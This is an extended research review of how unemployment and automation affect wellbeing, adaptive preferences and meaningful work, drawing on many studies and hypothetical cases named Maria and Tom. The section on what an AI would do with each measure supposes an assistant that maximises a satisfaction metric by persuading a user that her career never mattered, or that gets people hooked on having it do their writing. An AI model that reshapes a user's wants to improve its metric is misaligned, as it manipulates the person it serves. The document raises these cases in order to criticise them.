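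Young people who had been unemployed for at least six months in a row came to care more about interesting work, relative to pay and security. The gap between the two sets of ratings, each on a four-point scale, shifted toward interesting work by an average of 0.21 points. Mlynek and colleagues suggest that unemployment makes people notice what a job gave them besides pay. Marie Jahoda, one of the Marienthal researchers, called these things the latent benefits of work.

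But the increase was clear only among people who were back in work or education by the second interview. Those who were unemployed at that point showed no significant change with the length of their unemployment. Returning to work may have revived people's interest in it, or people whose interest grew may have been more likely to return. The study is evidence against the idea that half a year without work is enough to destroy the wish for meaningful work, but it does not show that people who remain unemployed come to want such work more.

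Longer unemployment may be different. Mlynek and colleagues describe a Swedish study by Nordenmark that followed unemployed people of working age for almost two years. Commitment to having a job fell among those who stayed unemployed throughout, fell even further among those who found unrewarding jobs, and rose among those who found stimulating ones. This is some of the best evidence that wants can shrink as Maria's did, and it also suggests that good work can strengthen them.

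In Poland, people who had been unemployed longer were both less ambitious and less satisfied with their lives. Soral, Bukowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged unemployment is associated with control loss*, surveyed 748 unemployed people and 307 workers of similar age, gender, education and place of residence. The longer people had been unemployed, the fewer personal projects they listed, the less they wanted control, the lower they rated their lives, and the more fear they reported. The desire for control seemed to recover a little among people out of work for more than a year, but the evidence for this was weak.

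Soral and colleagues compared different people at one time, so they could not show that unemployment caused these differences. For example, people with fewer plans may take longer to find a job. Someone with no current projects may also still want many things. Even so, if long unemployment leads people to give up their plans, the Polish results suggest that this usually doesn't make them content.

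People may also work less because leisure has become more appealing. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) estimated how improvements in computer games had affected the working hours of young American men since 2004. They argue that gaming is a "leisure luxury" for these men, meaning that when their free time grows, their gaming time grows by a larger proportion. They calculate that improvements in games and other recreational computing would reduce young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3.0 per cent. That would account for 38 to 79 per cent of the difference between the decline in their hours and the smaller decline in older men's.

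If this is right, the young men chose to work less because one of their other options improved, not because good jobs were out of reach, so their choice is not an adaptive preference. But the estimate comes from a model of how people divide their time, and it cannot show whether the men are satisfied with their lives. Shorter hours alone also would not show why a particular person's preferences changed. Tom might have stopped wanting to be needed because he gave up hope of it, or because he found that he enjoyed his free time more. AI could cause both kinds of change at once if it took away jobs and made entertainment better.

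### How often people end up like Maria

None of these studies tracked both what people wanted and how satisfied they were from before they lost their jobs until years afterwards, so they don't show how many unemployed people both want less and feel content. The Marienthal study comes closest to showing that such people exist, but the researchers inferred contentment from visits and conversations, and much of what they interpreted as people wanting less may have been a loss of hope.

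The idea that deprived people typically grow content is therefore mostly an assumption, and the evidence is against it for people who fall into poverty in a rich country. A government that tracked life satisfaction in Germany would see that poverty makes people's lives worse, even years after they become poor. This weakens the practical case for distrusting what people say about their own lives, but it does not refute the argument from adaptation, which needs only some real cases. Such cases are most likely among the people the German study had to leave out because they were already poor.

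To find out how common Maria's case is, researchers would need to ask workers what they want while they still have their jobs. Several years later, they would need to ask again those who had lost their jobs. They would then have to offer some of those who were content their old work back at the old pay and see who accepted.

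## What losing paid work does to wellbeing

If people seldom become content after losing their work, it matters how much they lose and what affects the size of that loss. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind review research on people who already live without ordinary jobs, including the unemployed, retirees, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. They conclude that people can live well without paid work but that many don't. They say the outcome depends on whether people chose to stop working, whether they can find the non-financial benefits of work elsewhere, and how their society treats people without jobs.

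### How researchers isolate the effect of job loss

Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but this alone doesn't show that unemployment makes them less satisfied. People who are depressed, for example, may be more likely to lose their jobs. Following the same people over time accounts for lasting differences between them, such as temperament. Even then, as *Job displacement and subjective well-being* explains, some people may have quit because their jobs had made them unhappy. Some economists therefore study only people whose employers closed down, because a closure puts people out of work regardless of their temperament or what they think of the job.

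Danish records link workers to their workplaces, hospital stays and dates of death, which makes very large studies of this kind possible. For *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (2011), Browning and Heinesen identified 33,070 men with steady full-time work whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. They compared these men with others whose workplaces were not shrinking.

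Closures are more common in some industries and regions, so the two groups still differed. To correct for this, Browning and Heinesen estimated the probability *p* that each man's workplace would close, given 56 characteristics such as his age, earnings, industry and past hospital stays. They then gave each man in the comparison group a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). A man with a 20 per cent chance counted for 0.25, and a man with a 2 per cent chance for about 0.02. After weighting, the groups matched closely, even on earlier suicide attempts and traffic accidents, which they had not used to estimate *p*.

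In the year of the closure, 0.36 per cent of the displaced men died, compared with 0.20 per cent of the weighted comparison group, so their death rate was 84 per cent higher. Over the 20 years, 11.7 per cent of the displaced men died, compared with 10.6 per cent of the comparison group, a rate 10 per cent higher. Chan and colleagues, who cite a later version of the study, give 79 per cent for the first year and 11 per cent "20 years later". The 11 per cent is probably also a total for the whole period, not the extra risk in the twentieth year.

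After the closures, about 17 extra men per 10,000 died in the first year and about 110 over 20 years. The gap in total deaths kept growing, so the closures did more than hasten deaths that were about to happen anyway.

Deaths from circulatory disease more than doubled in the first year. Suicides rose about fourfold, but only 15 of the displaced men killed themselves that year, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Hospital admissions for mental illness rose by 61 per cent. Cancer deaths did not rise significantly, as they probably would have if the displaced men had simply been sicker to begin with.

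American men fared about as badly. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found in *Job Displacement and Mortality* that death rates among long-serving workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100 per cent higher in the year after they lost their jobs. Twenty years later, their yearly risk of dying was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. But this study covered downsizing, in which employers may dismiss less healthy workers, so the Danish closures better isolate the effect of job loss.

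Smoking may be part of the explanation. *Losing Heart?* (Black, Devereux and Salvanes, 2012) tracked Norwegian men and women, mostly in their early forties, from five years before displacement to seven years after. Losing a job harmed the cardiovascular health of both sexes, largely because people smoked more.

Many people become less happy with their lives when they lose a job, though few die because of it. *Life satisfaction and unemployment* (Longhi, Nandi and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found an overall negative effect of unemployment on wellbeing of 0.32 standard deviations. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, the typical unemployed person has lower wellbeing than about 63 per cent of people with jobs.

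### Whether the harm outlasts unemployment

Some researchers think unemployment leaves a scar, meaning that people who find a new job remain less satisfied than if they had never lost the old one. According to Chan and colleagues, a recent American study used updated methods and found no scar. A later German study applied the same methods and found that people's wellbeing was still lower at least five years after they returned to work.

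British data suggest that life satisfaction recovers when unemployed people return to work. In *The Restorative Effect of Work after Unemployment*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues analysed 4,221 spells of unemployment between 1991 and 2008. People's life satisfaction fell when they lost their jobs and stayed low while they were unemployed. It rose slightly above their personal baseline in their first year back at work, then returned to it. Their life satisfaction recovered even when the new job was worse than the old one.

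The choice of baseline may make recovery look easier than it was. Zhou and colleagues describe the baseline as a person's average satisfaction over all the survey years, including the unhappy ones. They got the same result with a second model that used the year before the job loss as the baseline, but satisfaction had already begun to fall by then.

*The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* reports a more pessimistic result. It follows 355 East Germans of the same age, half of whom had been affected by unemployment by age 23. Twenty years later only 2 per cent were out of work, yet those who had never been unemployed were still more satisfied. However, the study compares different people, and whatever made some more likely to lose jobs may also have made them less satisfied. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether unemployment has a lasting effect on life satisfaction,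 and the answer may differ between countries.

### Why unemployed people can dislike their lives and enjoy their days

Life satisfaction and affective wellbeing diverge more in unemployment than in almost any other circumstance. For *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Each person divided the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, and rated how strongly they had felt several emotions during each one, from 0 to 10. An episode's score is the average rating for positive emotions minus the average for negative ones. The day's score is the average of the episode scores, weighted by duration.

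Employed people rated their lives at 7.1 out of 10 and unemployed people at 4.6, but their scores for the day were almost identical, at 4.23 and 4.24.

Two effects on the day's average score cancelled out. The unemployed felt worse than the employed during nearly every activity both groups did, including meals, television and time with friends. Knabe and colleagues call this the saddening effect. To estimate it, they kept the employed people's timetable but replaced their feelings during shared activities with those of the unemployed, which lowered the score by 0.45 points. But the unemployed had no working hours, and work was among the least pleasant parts of an employee's day. Switching to the timetable of the unemployed raised the score by 0.46 points. The employed felt better on Sundays, when most of them were free too.

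These people may not be typical, since only about 15 per cent of the unemployed people the interviewers approached took part. *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2020) found a similar pattern in a nationally representative British survey, although the survey included only 123 unemployed people. They were 1.4 points less satisfied with their lives than employed people on a 0–10 scale, but enjoyed their days slightly more, at 5.47 compared with 5.29 on a 1–7 scale. The difference in enjoyment almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for income and other characteristics.

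American results are mixed. Hoang and Knabe report that one study found that people who had recently lost their jobs felt sadder and in more pain over the day as a whole, but no less happy and no more stressed. Dolan, Kudrna and Stone (2016) used a broader sample in *The Measure Matters* and found that unemployed people rated their lives lower than people with jobs did, but that the two groups' feelings during the day did not differ significantly. The safest conclusion is that unemployment harms people's daily mood much less than it harms their view of their lives.

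Knabe and colleagues suggest that people get used to their new days but still believe that a good life includes a job. If so, most unemployed people differ from Maria, because they still want what they lost. But when Maria says she is content, she may be describing pleasant days in the flat, and she might give a much lower answer if someone asked her to rate her life as a whole.

### What an AI would do with each measure

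If Maria's assistant tried to maximise how she feels from hour to hour, it would have little reason to help her find work. Unemployed people in both Germany and Britain enjoyed looking for a job less than any other activity, and if Maria found one, she would spend much of her week working, which is also unpleasant. Suggesting an afternoon with friends would serve the assistant's goal better. An AI that advised a government on the same basis might treat mass unemployment as harmless, because average mood can stay level even while a few people become desperate enough to kill themselves.

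An assistant that maximised Maria's life satisfaction would have a strong reason to help her back into work. But it could also raise her satisfaction rating by persuading her that a career was never important. The assistant would then have given her an adaptive preference.

Mortality data are harder to manipulate, and they show harm that people's reports of their days can miss. A health service could use them as a reason to offer help with depression and drinking in the same month that a factory closes. They are much less useful to an assistant that serves one person, because knowing that there are 17 extra deaths per 10,000 people is very little help in deciding what Maria should do next. They also can't show whether she would rather translate or do something else.

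### Whether people chose to stop working

Retirees don't have jobs either, and most of them do well. Chan and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70 per cent changed little, 25 per cent dipped and then recovered, and 5 per cent steadily improved. No group had a lasting fall, although the study included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring. *Well-being balance and lived experiences*, a survey, found the highest wellbeing among retirees and homemakers and the lowest among unemployed people looking for a job.

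The obvious difference is that many retirees wanted to stop working. Between 20 and 30 per cent of workers say they had to retire, for example because they fell ill, lost their job or had to care for someone. These people report worse physical and mental wellbeing than those who retired by choice, even when researchers allow for health, income and other life events. But the illness or layoff that forced someone to retire could also make them unhappy in ways a survey doesn't record.

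For mothers, too, what they wanted mattered more than whether they had a job. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which the mothers with the poorest adjustment were those who were at home but wanted to work. They did worse than mothers who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home. This may be partly because mothers who are unhappy at home come to want a job.

These results seem to favour the actual-preference view, because people did better when their situation matched what they wanted. But an AI could produce that match either by helping a mother who wants to work find a job or by influencing her until she no longer wants one. The study cannot show whether the second way would be as good for her, because it did not follow mothers whose wishes had changed under this kind of influence.

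Even a retirement that people chose and enjoy can harm them in ways they don't notice. Researchers have used differences between countries' retirement rules to show that retiring early reduces cognitive ability. A retiree whose memory is slowly getting worse may still rate her life highly.

### The norm to work

Unemployment does more harm in countries with a stronger norm to work, according to the same meta-analysis of 29 studies. In a German study that Chan and colleagues describe, unemployed people who reached retirement age became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although their income and daily routine had hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when people without work passed their country's early retirement age. Chan and colleagues infer that people suffer from being able-bodied and jobless at an age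 when others expect them to work.

Another possible explanation is that people who retire can stop worrying about whether they will ever find a job. The British study by Zhou and colleagues seems to conflict with the German one, because people who left unemployment without finding work remained less satisfied than before. But that group included people who were long-term sick or looking after family, and the study covered nobody over 60, so it provides little evidence about ordinary retirement.

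If the norm causes much of the harm, a change of label could make people more satisfied. Maria's assistant could encourage her to think of herself as retired. This might free her from other people's disapproval, which would be a benefit. Or it might help her forget that she would still like to work. The German study can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measured people's satisfaction, not whether they would have accepted a job.

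The norm also affects people in ways that are hard to predict. In a study of British households, Longhi and colleagues found that unemployment reduced life satisfaction more among men with egalitarian views about gender than among men with traditional views. Men who strongly identified with their work also lost more. Among women, those with traditional views lost more. Researchers often attribute the fact that men usually suffer more from unemployment than women to the expectation that men should provide for their families, but that expectation alone does not explain these results.

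### Unemployment among other people

Unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, others in the household or more people of the same sex in the region are also out of work. The effect of a partner's unemployment appears for men but is unclear for women. People who still have jobs can become less happy as unemployment rises around them, perhaps because they fear for their own jobs or feel unable to leave ones they dislike.

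Browning and Heinesen found that job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. The evidence that unemployment lowers satisfaction less in such places comes from a different country and different methods, so both findings may not hold in the same town. If they did, people would feel less bad about unemployment in the places where it was most likely to kill them. An AI that used satisfaction to decide whom to help would then direct help away from the people in the most danger.

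### Safety nets and dependence

Money and public services reduce some of the harm. In a study that Chan and colleagues cite, plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Savings protected the Americans but made no measurable difference in Europe, perhaps because Europeans could rely on public support. Americans and Europeans also have different attitudes to work, so comparisons within the United States are more informative. In states with more generous unemployment benefits, unemployment had a smaller effect on suicide and on how healthy people said they were.

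However, safety nets do not remove the harm. Denmark has a strong welfare state, but the rise in deaths there in the first year was in the same range as in Pennsylvania.

Support can also leave people dependent on whoever provides it. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. These jobs were secure, well paid and often undemanding. Public employees in Arab countries report higher life satisfaction than private employees. Many young people preferred to stay unemployed and wait for a government post. After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private jobs and cut subsidies on necessities. When people objected, the authorities often restricted civic life and increased repression.

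Financially dependent spouses face a similar risk within a household. Having their own earnings makes women better able to leave unhappy marriages but no more likely to leave happy ones. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, partly because many women had given up paid work to raise children.

Tom could face the same danger, even in the version where he has stopped wanting to be needed. He may be satisfied as long as his payments arrive, but if he has lost his skills and the government cuts the payments, he may have no way to replace the income. Asking him today how satisfied he is would not reveal this risk.

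### How far the evidence applies to AI

AI could abolish whole occupations, so people who lost their jobs might find no similar work. The British study suggests that they could still recover, because even people who took worse jobs regained their earlier life satisfaction. But those people had all found paid work. If AI left too few jobs of any kind, evidence about people who remain unemployed would be a better guide. Chan and colleagues report that their wellbeing gets worse over time, while the German research on adaptation found that it stays about equally low.

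The extent of displacement by AI would matter too, because the norm to work might fade if almost everyone stopped working but would probably survive if only some occupations disappeared. The labour market of late 2026 looked more like the second case. The closure studies also provide little evidence about people whom employers never hired, because they follow workers who already had steady jobs.

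Better compensation would remove some of the harm, but probably not all of it. Longhi and colleagues still found a fall in life satisfaction after adjusting statistically for changes in household income. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nobody in the study received a payment to replace a lost salary. People who had to retire but receive a good pension are closer to Tom, and they tend to do worse than people who chose to retire on similar incomes. But the people around them expect someone their age to stop working, and Tom wouldn't have that if he is 40.

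## The meaning people find in work and how automation affects it

Tom's payments replace his whole salary, so if losing his job has harmed him, he must have lost something besides money. People often call what he lost "meaning", but they use the word for everything from pride in a well-built bridge to having someone to eat lunch with. An AI meant to protect the meaning people find in work would need a narrower definition.

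### Meaning, enjoyment, pay and status

People find meaning in their work when they see it as significant or as serving a purpose, and so worth doing for more than the pay. Meaning differs from enjoyment. A hospice nurse may find great meaning in a night shift she dreads, and a computer game tester may enjoy every hour of a job he thinks is pointless. Meaning also differs from status, which depends on what other people think, so everyone may admire a lawyer who privately believes his work does no good.

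Someone can find a job meaningful and still prefer to give it up. A nurse, for example, might retire early because she is exhausted, without ever doubting that her work mattered.

Work can also feel more meaningful than it is. Suppose a chemist spends thirty years developing a drug and dies believing that it saves lives, but all her results came from a faulty instrument. Her work felt meaningful to her, but it achieved nothing. Some philosophers, including Susan Wolf, think that a meaningful activity must both engage the person and have real value. Surveys can measure only how meaningful people's work feels to them.

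### Jahoda's latent benefits and Fryer's objection

Marie Jahoda drew on her research in Marienthal to explain why unemployment hurts people. She called pay the manifest benefit of a job, because it is the reason people take one. She thought that a job also has five latent benefits, which people get without looking for them:

- **Time structure:** working hours divide up the day and separate the week from the weekend.
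- **Social contact:** people regularly meet others outside their own family.
- **Status:** a job gives people a recognised place in society and an answer when strangers ask what they do.
- **Regular activity:** people have to get up and do things even when they don't feel like it.
- **Shared purpose:** people take part in something that they could not do alone.

Of the benefits that work provides, only shared purpose is close to meaning in the narrow sense. A clerk who files reports that nobody reads may lack that purpose but still has colleagues, a job title and a daily routine.

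David Fryer, a British psychologist, objected in the 1980s that Jahoda made people seem too passive, as if they needed an employer to organise their lives. He argued that people try to plan and direct their own lives, and that unemployment harms them mainly by leaving them poor and unsure of their future. An unemployed man may know how he wants to spend his day, for example, but stay at home because he can't afford the bus.

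If Fryer is right, Tom should do fairly well as long as his payments are generous and secure. But if Jahoda is right, he will suffer even with such payments unless he finds the five benefits somewhere else.

Creed and Macintyre (2001) tested both explanations in *The Relative Effects of Deprivation of the Latent and Manifest Benefits of Employment*, a survey of 248 unemployed Australians. Wellbeing was lower among people with more money worries and among people who were missing more of the latent benefits, so each explanation seems partly right. But a survey like this can't rule out that unhappy people judge both their finances and their access to the latent benefits more negatively. An experiment that gave some people a job and others the same amount of money would be more convincing.

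### What people do when they have the money anyway

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues report an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They randomly assigned some refugees to paid work, gave others the same weekly amount in cash, and gave a third group neither. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash did. The workers also seem to have noticed the benefit, because 66 per cent were willing to keep working temporarily without pay.

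This is strong evidence that people value work for more than its income. But the refugees had very little else to do, and someone with a car, a garden and a circle of friends might gain much less from a job. The experiment also can't separate meaning from the other latent benefits. The refugees may have valued the routine or the company more than any sense of purpose.

In October 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2023) evaluated the scheme in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* by randomly dividing participants into an earlier and a later wave and comparing those who had started work with those still waiting. Those with jobs had higher incomes and more security. They also had more structure to their days, social contact, status and shared purpose,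 four of the benefits Jahoda had listed. Their physical health did not measurably change.

Participants' incomes rose when they started work, so the Austrian results alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from the work itself. But they show that people who have been unemployed for a long time can regain the latent benefits. Kasy and Lehner found no effect on participants' patience or willingness to take risks, which suggests that getting a job does not by itself change these basic preferences.

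Lottery winners can afford to give up their jobs, but in studies of winners, 85 to 89 per cent kept working. In *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* (2004), Arvey, Harpaz and Liao found that winners were more likely to continue if work was important to them and less likely if they had won a very large sum.

The effect of the prize's size suggests that some winners kept working because they still needed the money, since a sum that pays off a mortgage may not support a family for forty years. Others may have cut their hours or left a job they disliked for one they preferred. The high percentage therefore shows that most people don't quickly stop working when they become richer, but it overstates how many would work if they never needed to earn money again.

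### Asking people what they would give up

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where he is a researcher, supported the study. He grouped workers by their main motivation. A third valued their job for its own sake, for example because it gave them a sense of purpose or let them learn. Pay and benefits mattered most to 26 per cent, belonging and socialising to 23 per cent, and recognition and prestige to 17 per cent. These proportions were similar across occupations and income levels.

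Jacobs also asked people how large a guaranteed income they would need before choosing to leave their job. Most would leave if it matched their current salary, but a fifth would stay even for 120 per cent of it. They were not mainly people with prestigious careers, since the share was 21 per cent among low earners, 22 per cent among high earners and 17 per cent among blue-collar workers.

People who valued work for its own sake wanted slightly more money to leave their jobs. Half of them would leave for 80 per cent of their pay or less, compared with 70 per cent for those who worked mainly for the money. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and other characteristics, the average difference was about two percentage points, or five to six when he took into account those who refused every offer. The typical worker who finds a job rewarding would therefore still accept a pay cut to leave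 it. The rewards could still be large, because the offer also includes forty free hours a week.

A hypothetical offer can show how people currently rank a job against money and free time, and whether some groups are more attached to work than others, but it is a poor guide to what they would do. Most of Jacobs's respondents said they would leave their jobs in exchange for their full salary, while most lottery winners stayed in theirs. Perhaps the winners had too little money to stop working, but it is also easier to say in a questionnaire that you would quit than to do it.

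The answers also can't show how people would feel afterwards. If Jahoda was right that people get some of the benefits of work without looking for them, many may not realise what they would miss until they lose it. People could also make the opposite mistake and cling to a job because they can't picture a good life without one. Someone who has never been able to afford to stop working has a strong incentive to come to value work, so attachment to work can itself be an adaptive preference.

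The offer also differs from automation because a woman who takes the guaranteed income can still believe that her firm needs her, and may even enjoy the thought of it struggling to replace her, whereas Tom's employer no longer needs him. Even if Tom had said in a survey that he would happily give up his job in return for 90 per cent of his salary, he might still be hurt that a machine can do it.

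Many Americans expect work to become less meaningful. In *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 70 per cent of workers said paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. Among all adults, 62 per cent expected most of the jobs available to be dull and unfulfilling, and 65 per cent agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. Respondents could agree with that last statement without expecting AI to have this effect.

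### How a machine that nobody uses can reduce meaning

Automation may make work less meaningful even for people who keep their jobs. The economist Joshua Gans builds a model of how this could happen. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, starts from two things that workers may value. One is producing something useful, and the other is knowing that the result depends on them. The model then works as follows:

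1. To judge how much depends on her, a worker compares what she produces with what would have existed without her.
2. When she learns of a machine that could do the task well, the result without her looks much better than it used to.
3. Her own contribution therefore seems smaller, although she produces exactly what she did before and nobody has bought the machine.
4. Because the job now means less to her, she needs more pay to be equally willing to do it. If her wages rise enough, her employer bears the cost. If they rise only partly, she bears some of it herself.
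5. Human work has become more expensive, so her employer has a stronger reason to buy the machine.

Suppose Maria still has her job and translates a leaflet for hospital patients that scores 100 for usefulness. Without her, a bilingual receptionist would have produced a rough version scoring 40, so Maria can credit herself with the other 60 points. If a software company then demonstrates a system whose leaflets would score 95, she can credit herself with only 5 points, even though her leaflet is as good as before.

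A second set of invented figures shows how the demonstration could help sell the machine. Maria's work is worth £100 a day to her employer. She would want £70 a day if the work meant nothing to her, but she accepts £60 because its meaning is worth £10 to her. After the demonstration, its meaning is worth only £2 to her, so she wants £68. The machine does equally good work and costs £65 a day to run.

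| Situation | Daily cost | What remains of the £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maria works, before the demonstration | £60 | £40 |
| Maria works, after the demonstration | £68 | £32 |
| The machine does the work | £65 | £35 |

Before the demonstration, the employer had no reason to buy the machine, because Maria was £5 a day cheaper. Afterwards she is £3 a day more expensive, so the developer can charge up to £3 on top of the running costs. The developer gains, but what remains of the £100 has fallen from £40 to £35. If Maria's employer had built the machine itself, it would have had a reason to keep quiet about it, since revealing it would mean paying her more or settling for the machine. The outside developer doesn't employ Maria, so it doesn't have to take her loss into account.

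Gans calls this a meaning externality, a harm to people outside the deal. He distinguishes a machine's quality from its public salience, which is how aware people are of what it can do. Better quality improves what the machine produces, but greater salience still weakens the worker's position even though it produces nothing.

The model shows what follows if people want their work to depend on them, but it doesn't measure how strongly they want this. Most workers already know that someone else could do their job. A nurse who hands over to a colleague at the end of a shift knows that her patients will be fine without her, and she may find her work just as meaningful. Gans's effect would be large only if people mind being replaceable by a machine much more than by a colleague, or if the machine leaves far fewer tasks where they make a difference.

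Gans cites evidence from twenty European countries that the use of industrial robots rose by an average of 389 per cent between 2005 and 2020, which corresponded to a 3.5 per cent loss of meaning in work for the average worker. That is a small loss for a nearly fivefold increase. The evidence also concerns robots that firms had installed, so we can infer little from it about the effect of machines that workers have only heard of.

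Gans counts the meaning people feel as a benefit even if it depends on a belief that an honest demonstration would correct. Maria's belief that patients depended on her was true until someone built the machine, and she learned of that change from the demonstration. She may be better off knowing the truth, but she would have felt the same loss if the demonstration had been fake and the machine didn't work, even though patients would still have depended on her as much as ever.

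Tom wants others really to depend on him, whereas Gans's model tracks whether people believe that others depend on them. If Tom's employer had secretly owned a machine that could replace him, he would have gone home satisfied every evening without getting what he wanted.

### What happens when people work with AI

Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of this belief. Participants in the United States and the Netherlands rated the same three advertising slogans for a public health campaign. The researchers told half of them that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI had. Those who thought AI had written them saw the task as slightly less meaningful and were 13 per cent less likely to volunteer a slogan of their own.

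This fits Gans's idea that just thinking about a capable machine can make people's own efforts seem less worthwhile. But the participants were rating slogans for a survey and had no advertising careers to lose. A closer test would show professional copywriters a machine that could do their work, then follow the copywriters for several months.

Using AI can also change how people feel about their work, and the effect seems to depend largely on how they use it. Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues gave about 270 professionals writing tasks like those in their jobs. Some wrote by hand, some developed their own ideas with AI, and some copied and pasted its answers. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) reports that copying reduced people's feeling that the text was theirs by nearly 20 per cent. It also reduced both their sense of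 meaning and their confidence that they could do the task alone by nearly 10 per cent. People who developed their own ideas with AI felt much the same as those who wrote by hand.

However, the people who copied rated their enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result up to 29 per cent higher than those who wrote by hand. Everyone then did a second task without AI. Those who had copied were now 21 per cent less satisfied with their results than those who had written by hand both times, and their sense of meaning had not recovered. The experiment took less than half an hour, so it can't show whether the effect would last even until the next day.

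An assistant that learned from how much people enjoyed each task would therefore learn to do all the writing. Yin thinks the early burst of enjoyment also makes people reluctant to go back to doing the task themselves. If so, the assistant would create the preference it then satisfied. This would not be an adaptive preference, since people could still write the text themselves, but their choice to keep copying would be weak evidence that copying was good for them.

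The conference poster *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli et al., 2026) also found that AI use reduced perceived meaning and the feeling of ownership among 408 participants, though less for people who were highly satisfied with their jobs.

Automation's effect on meaning also depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it did only the tedious ones, the work left for people might become more meaningful. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well, then used a language model to estimate ratings for about 10,000 more. They treated a task as exposed to AI if it scored high on an index based on patents. Workers associated exposed tasks more with creativity, happiness and the freedom to decide how to do them. They associated less exposed tasks more with noticing other people's emotions, meeting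 in person, building relationships and supporting social connection.

When the researchers repeated the analysis using only the ratings from real workers, six of these seven differences remained, but the one for creativity did not. The differences in happiness and freedom are therefore better supported than the claim that AI will take over creative work. The survey also asked whether each task felt meaningful or worthwhile, and this was not among the seven differences, so the results do not show that AI can do the tasks people find most meaningful. They suggest that automation might leave people with jobs that have plenty of social contact but less freedom. A teacher who likes planning lessons more than calming down a class would be worse off, while a colleague with the opposite preference might be better off.

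### Whether automation takes away achievement

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm give a reason to expect automation to make work less meaningful. They think achievement is an important part of meaningful work, and that the size of an achievement depends on the value of the result, how the person helped to cause it, how much effort and commitment it took, and whether they acted voluntarily. Automation threatens the first three. An engineer who used to design bridges and now approves an AI's designs contributes less to each bridge and puts in less effort. If AI can produce good designs in minutes, his own designs may also be worth less.

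Danaher and Nyholm identify three roles that automation may leave to people: supervising a machine, maintaining it or following its instructions. Their example of supervision is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The engineers who built it can't take credit for its winning moves, because they didn't work them out, but building a program that could find them was a remarkable achievement. Supervising or designing a machine sometimes replaces one achievement with another at least as great.

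In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Lucas Scripter (2024) objects that Danaher and Nyholm's argument could support either of two conclusions. The weaker is that automation will remove some opportunities for achievement. The stronger is that it will leave fewer of them overall, which requires the further premise that automation removes more jobs and tasks suited to achievement than it creates. Danaher and Nyholm do not show that it does. An architect who no longer draws her own floor plans, for instance, might use AI to design a school she could never have designed alone.

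Scripter also questions one of their examples, a warehouse worker who collects orders along a route planned by an algorithm and doesn't dare leave it. Picking items off shelves was never much of an achievement, so the algorithm can't have taken much away in that respect. The worker instead lacks control over his own work, a problem Scripter calls an autonomy gap. Letting him choose the route might therefore help, whereas giving him a more difficult one would do nothing for his autonomy.

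Scripter is right that the stronger conclusion remains unproved. But even if only the weaker one holds, some people could be worse off, because those who lose opportunities may not be those who gain them. If AI lets a few young architects design whole districts and leaves older ones without work, achievement in the profession might increase, but the older architects would benefit little.

Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther add that automation may also remove people's reason to try. As Scripter explains their argument, people can't sensibly set out to produce a valuable result if a machine will produce it whether they try or not. They can still do the task as a hobby, but not in order to get it done. This suggests one way the first Tom could turn into the second. He still wants to be needed at first, but he sees no point in trying and eventually stops wanting to be needed.

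### Whether people can find meaning outside jobs

Many writers think these worries overstate the importance of paid work to a meaningful life. The physicist Max Tegmark lists sports, hobbies, families, clubs and religious groups among the places where people can find meaning and purpose. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, points out that many activities are very meaningful without being work. Danaher goes further and argues that work is on balance bad for people. He thinks people could find excellence, community and status in leisure and voluntary activities, but mostly don't because they have to spend their time earning money.

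According to Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, people before industrialisation had little sense that work could be dignified or meaningful in itself, and their place in a close social world defined them more than their jobs did. If so, the attachment to work that Jacobs found is not a fixed part of human nature, and people who grow up in a society with few jobs may not miss them.

Jacobs's own survey suggests that people would look for substitutes. Workers who valued their jobs for reasons other than money were more likely to say that they would volunteer or do something similar if they received a guaranteed income and could no longer do their job. But Jahoda doubted that voluntary activities could fully replace employment, because people don't have to turn up to choir practice the way they do to work. Part of what a job gives them depends on that obligation. Tom's payments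 remove it, so he would have to motivate himself to get up.

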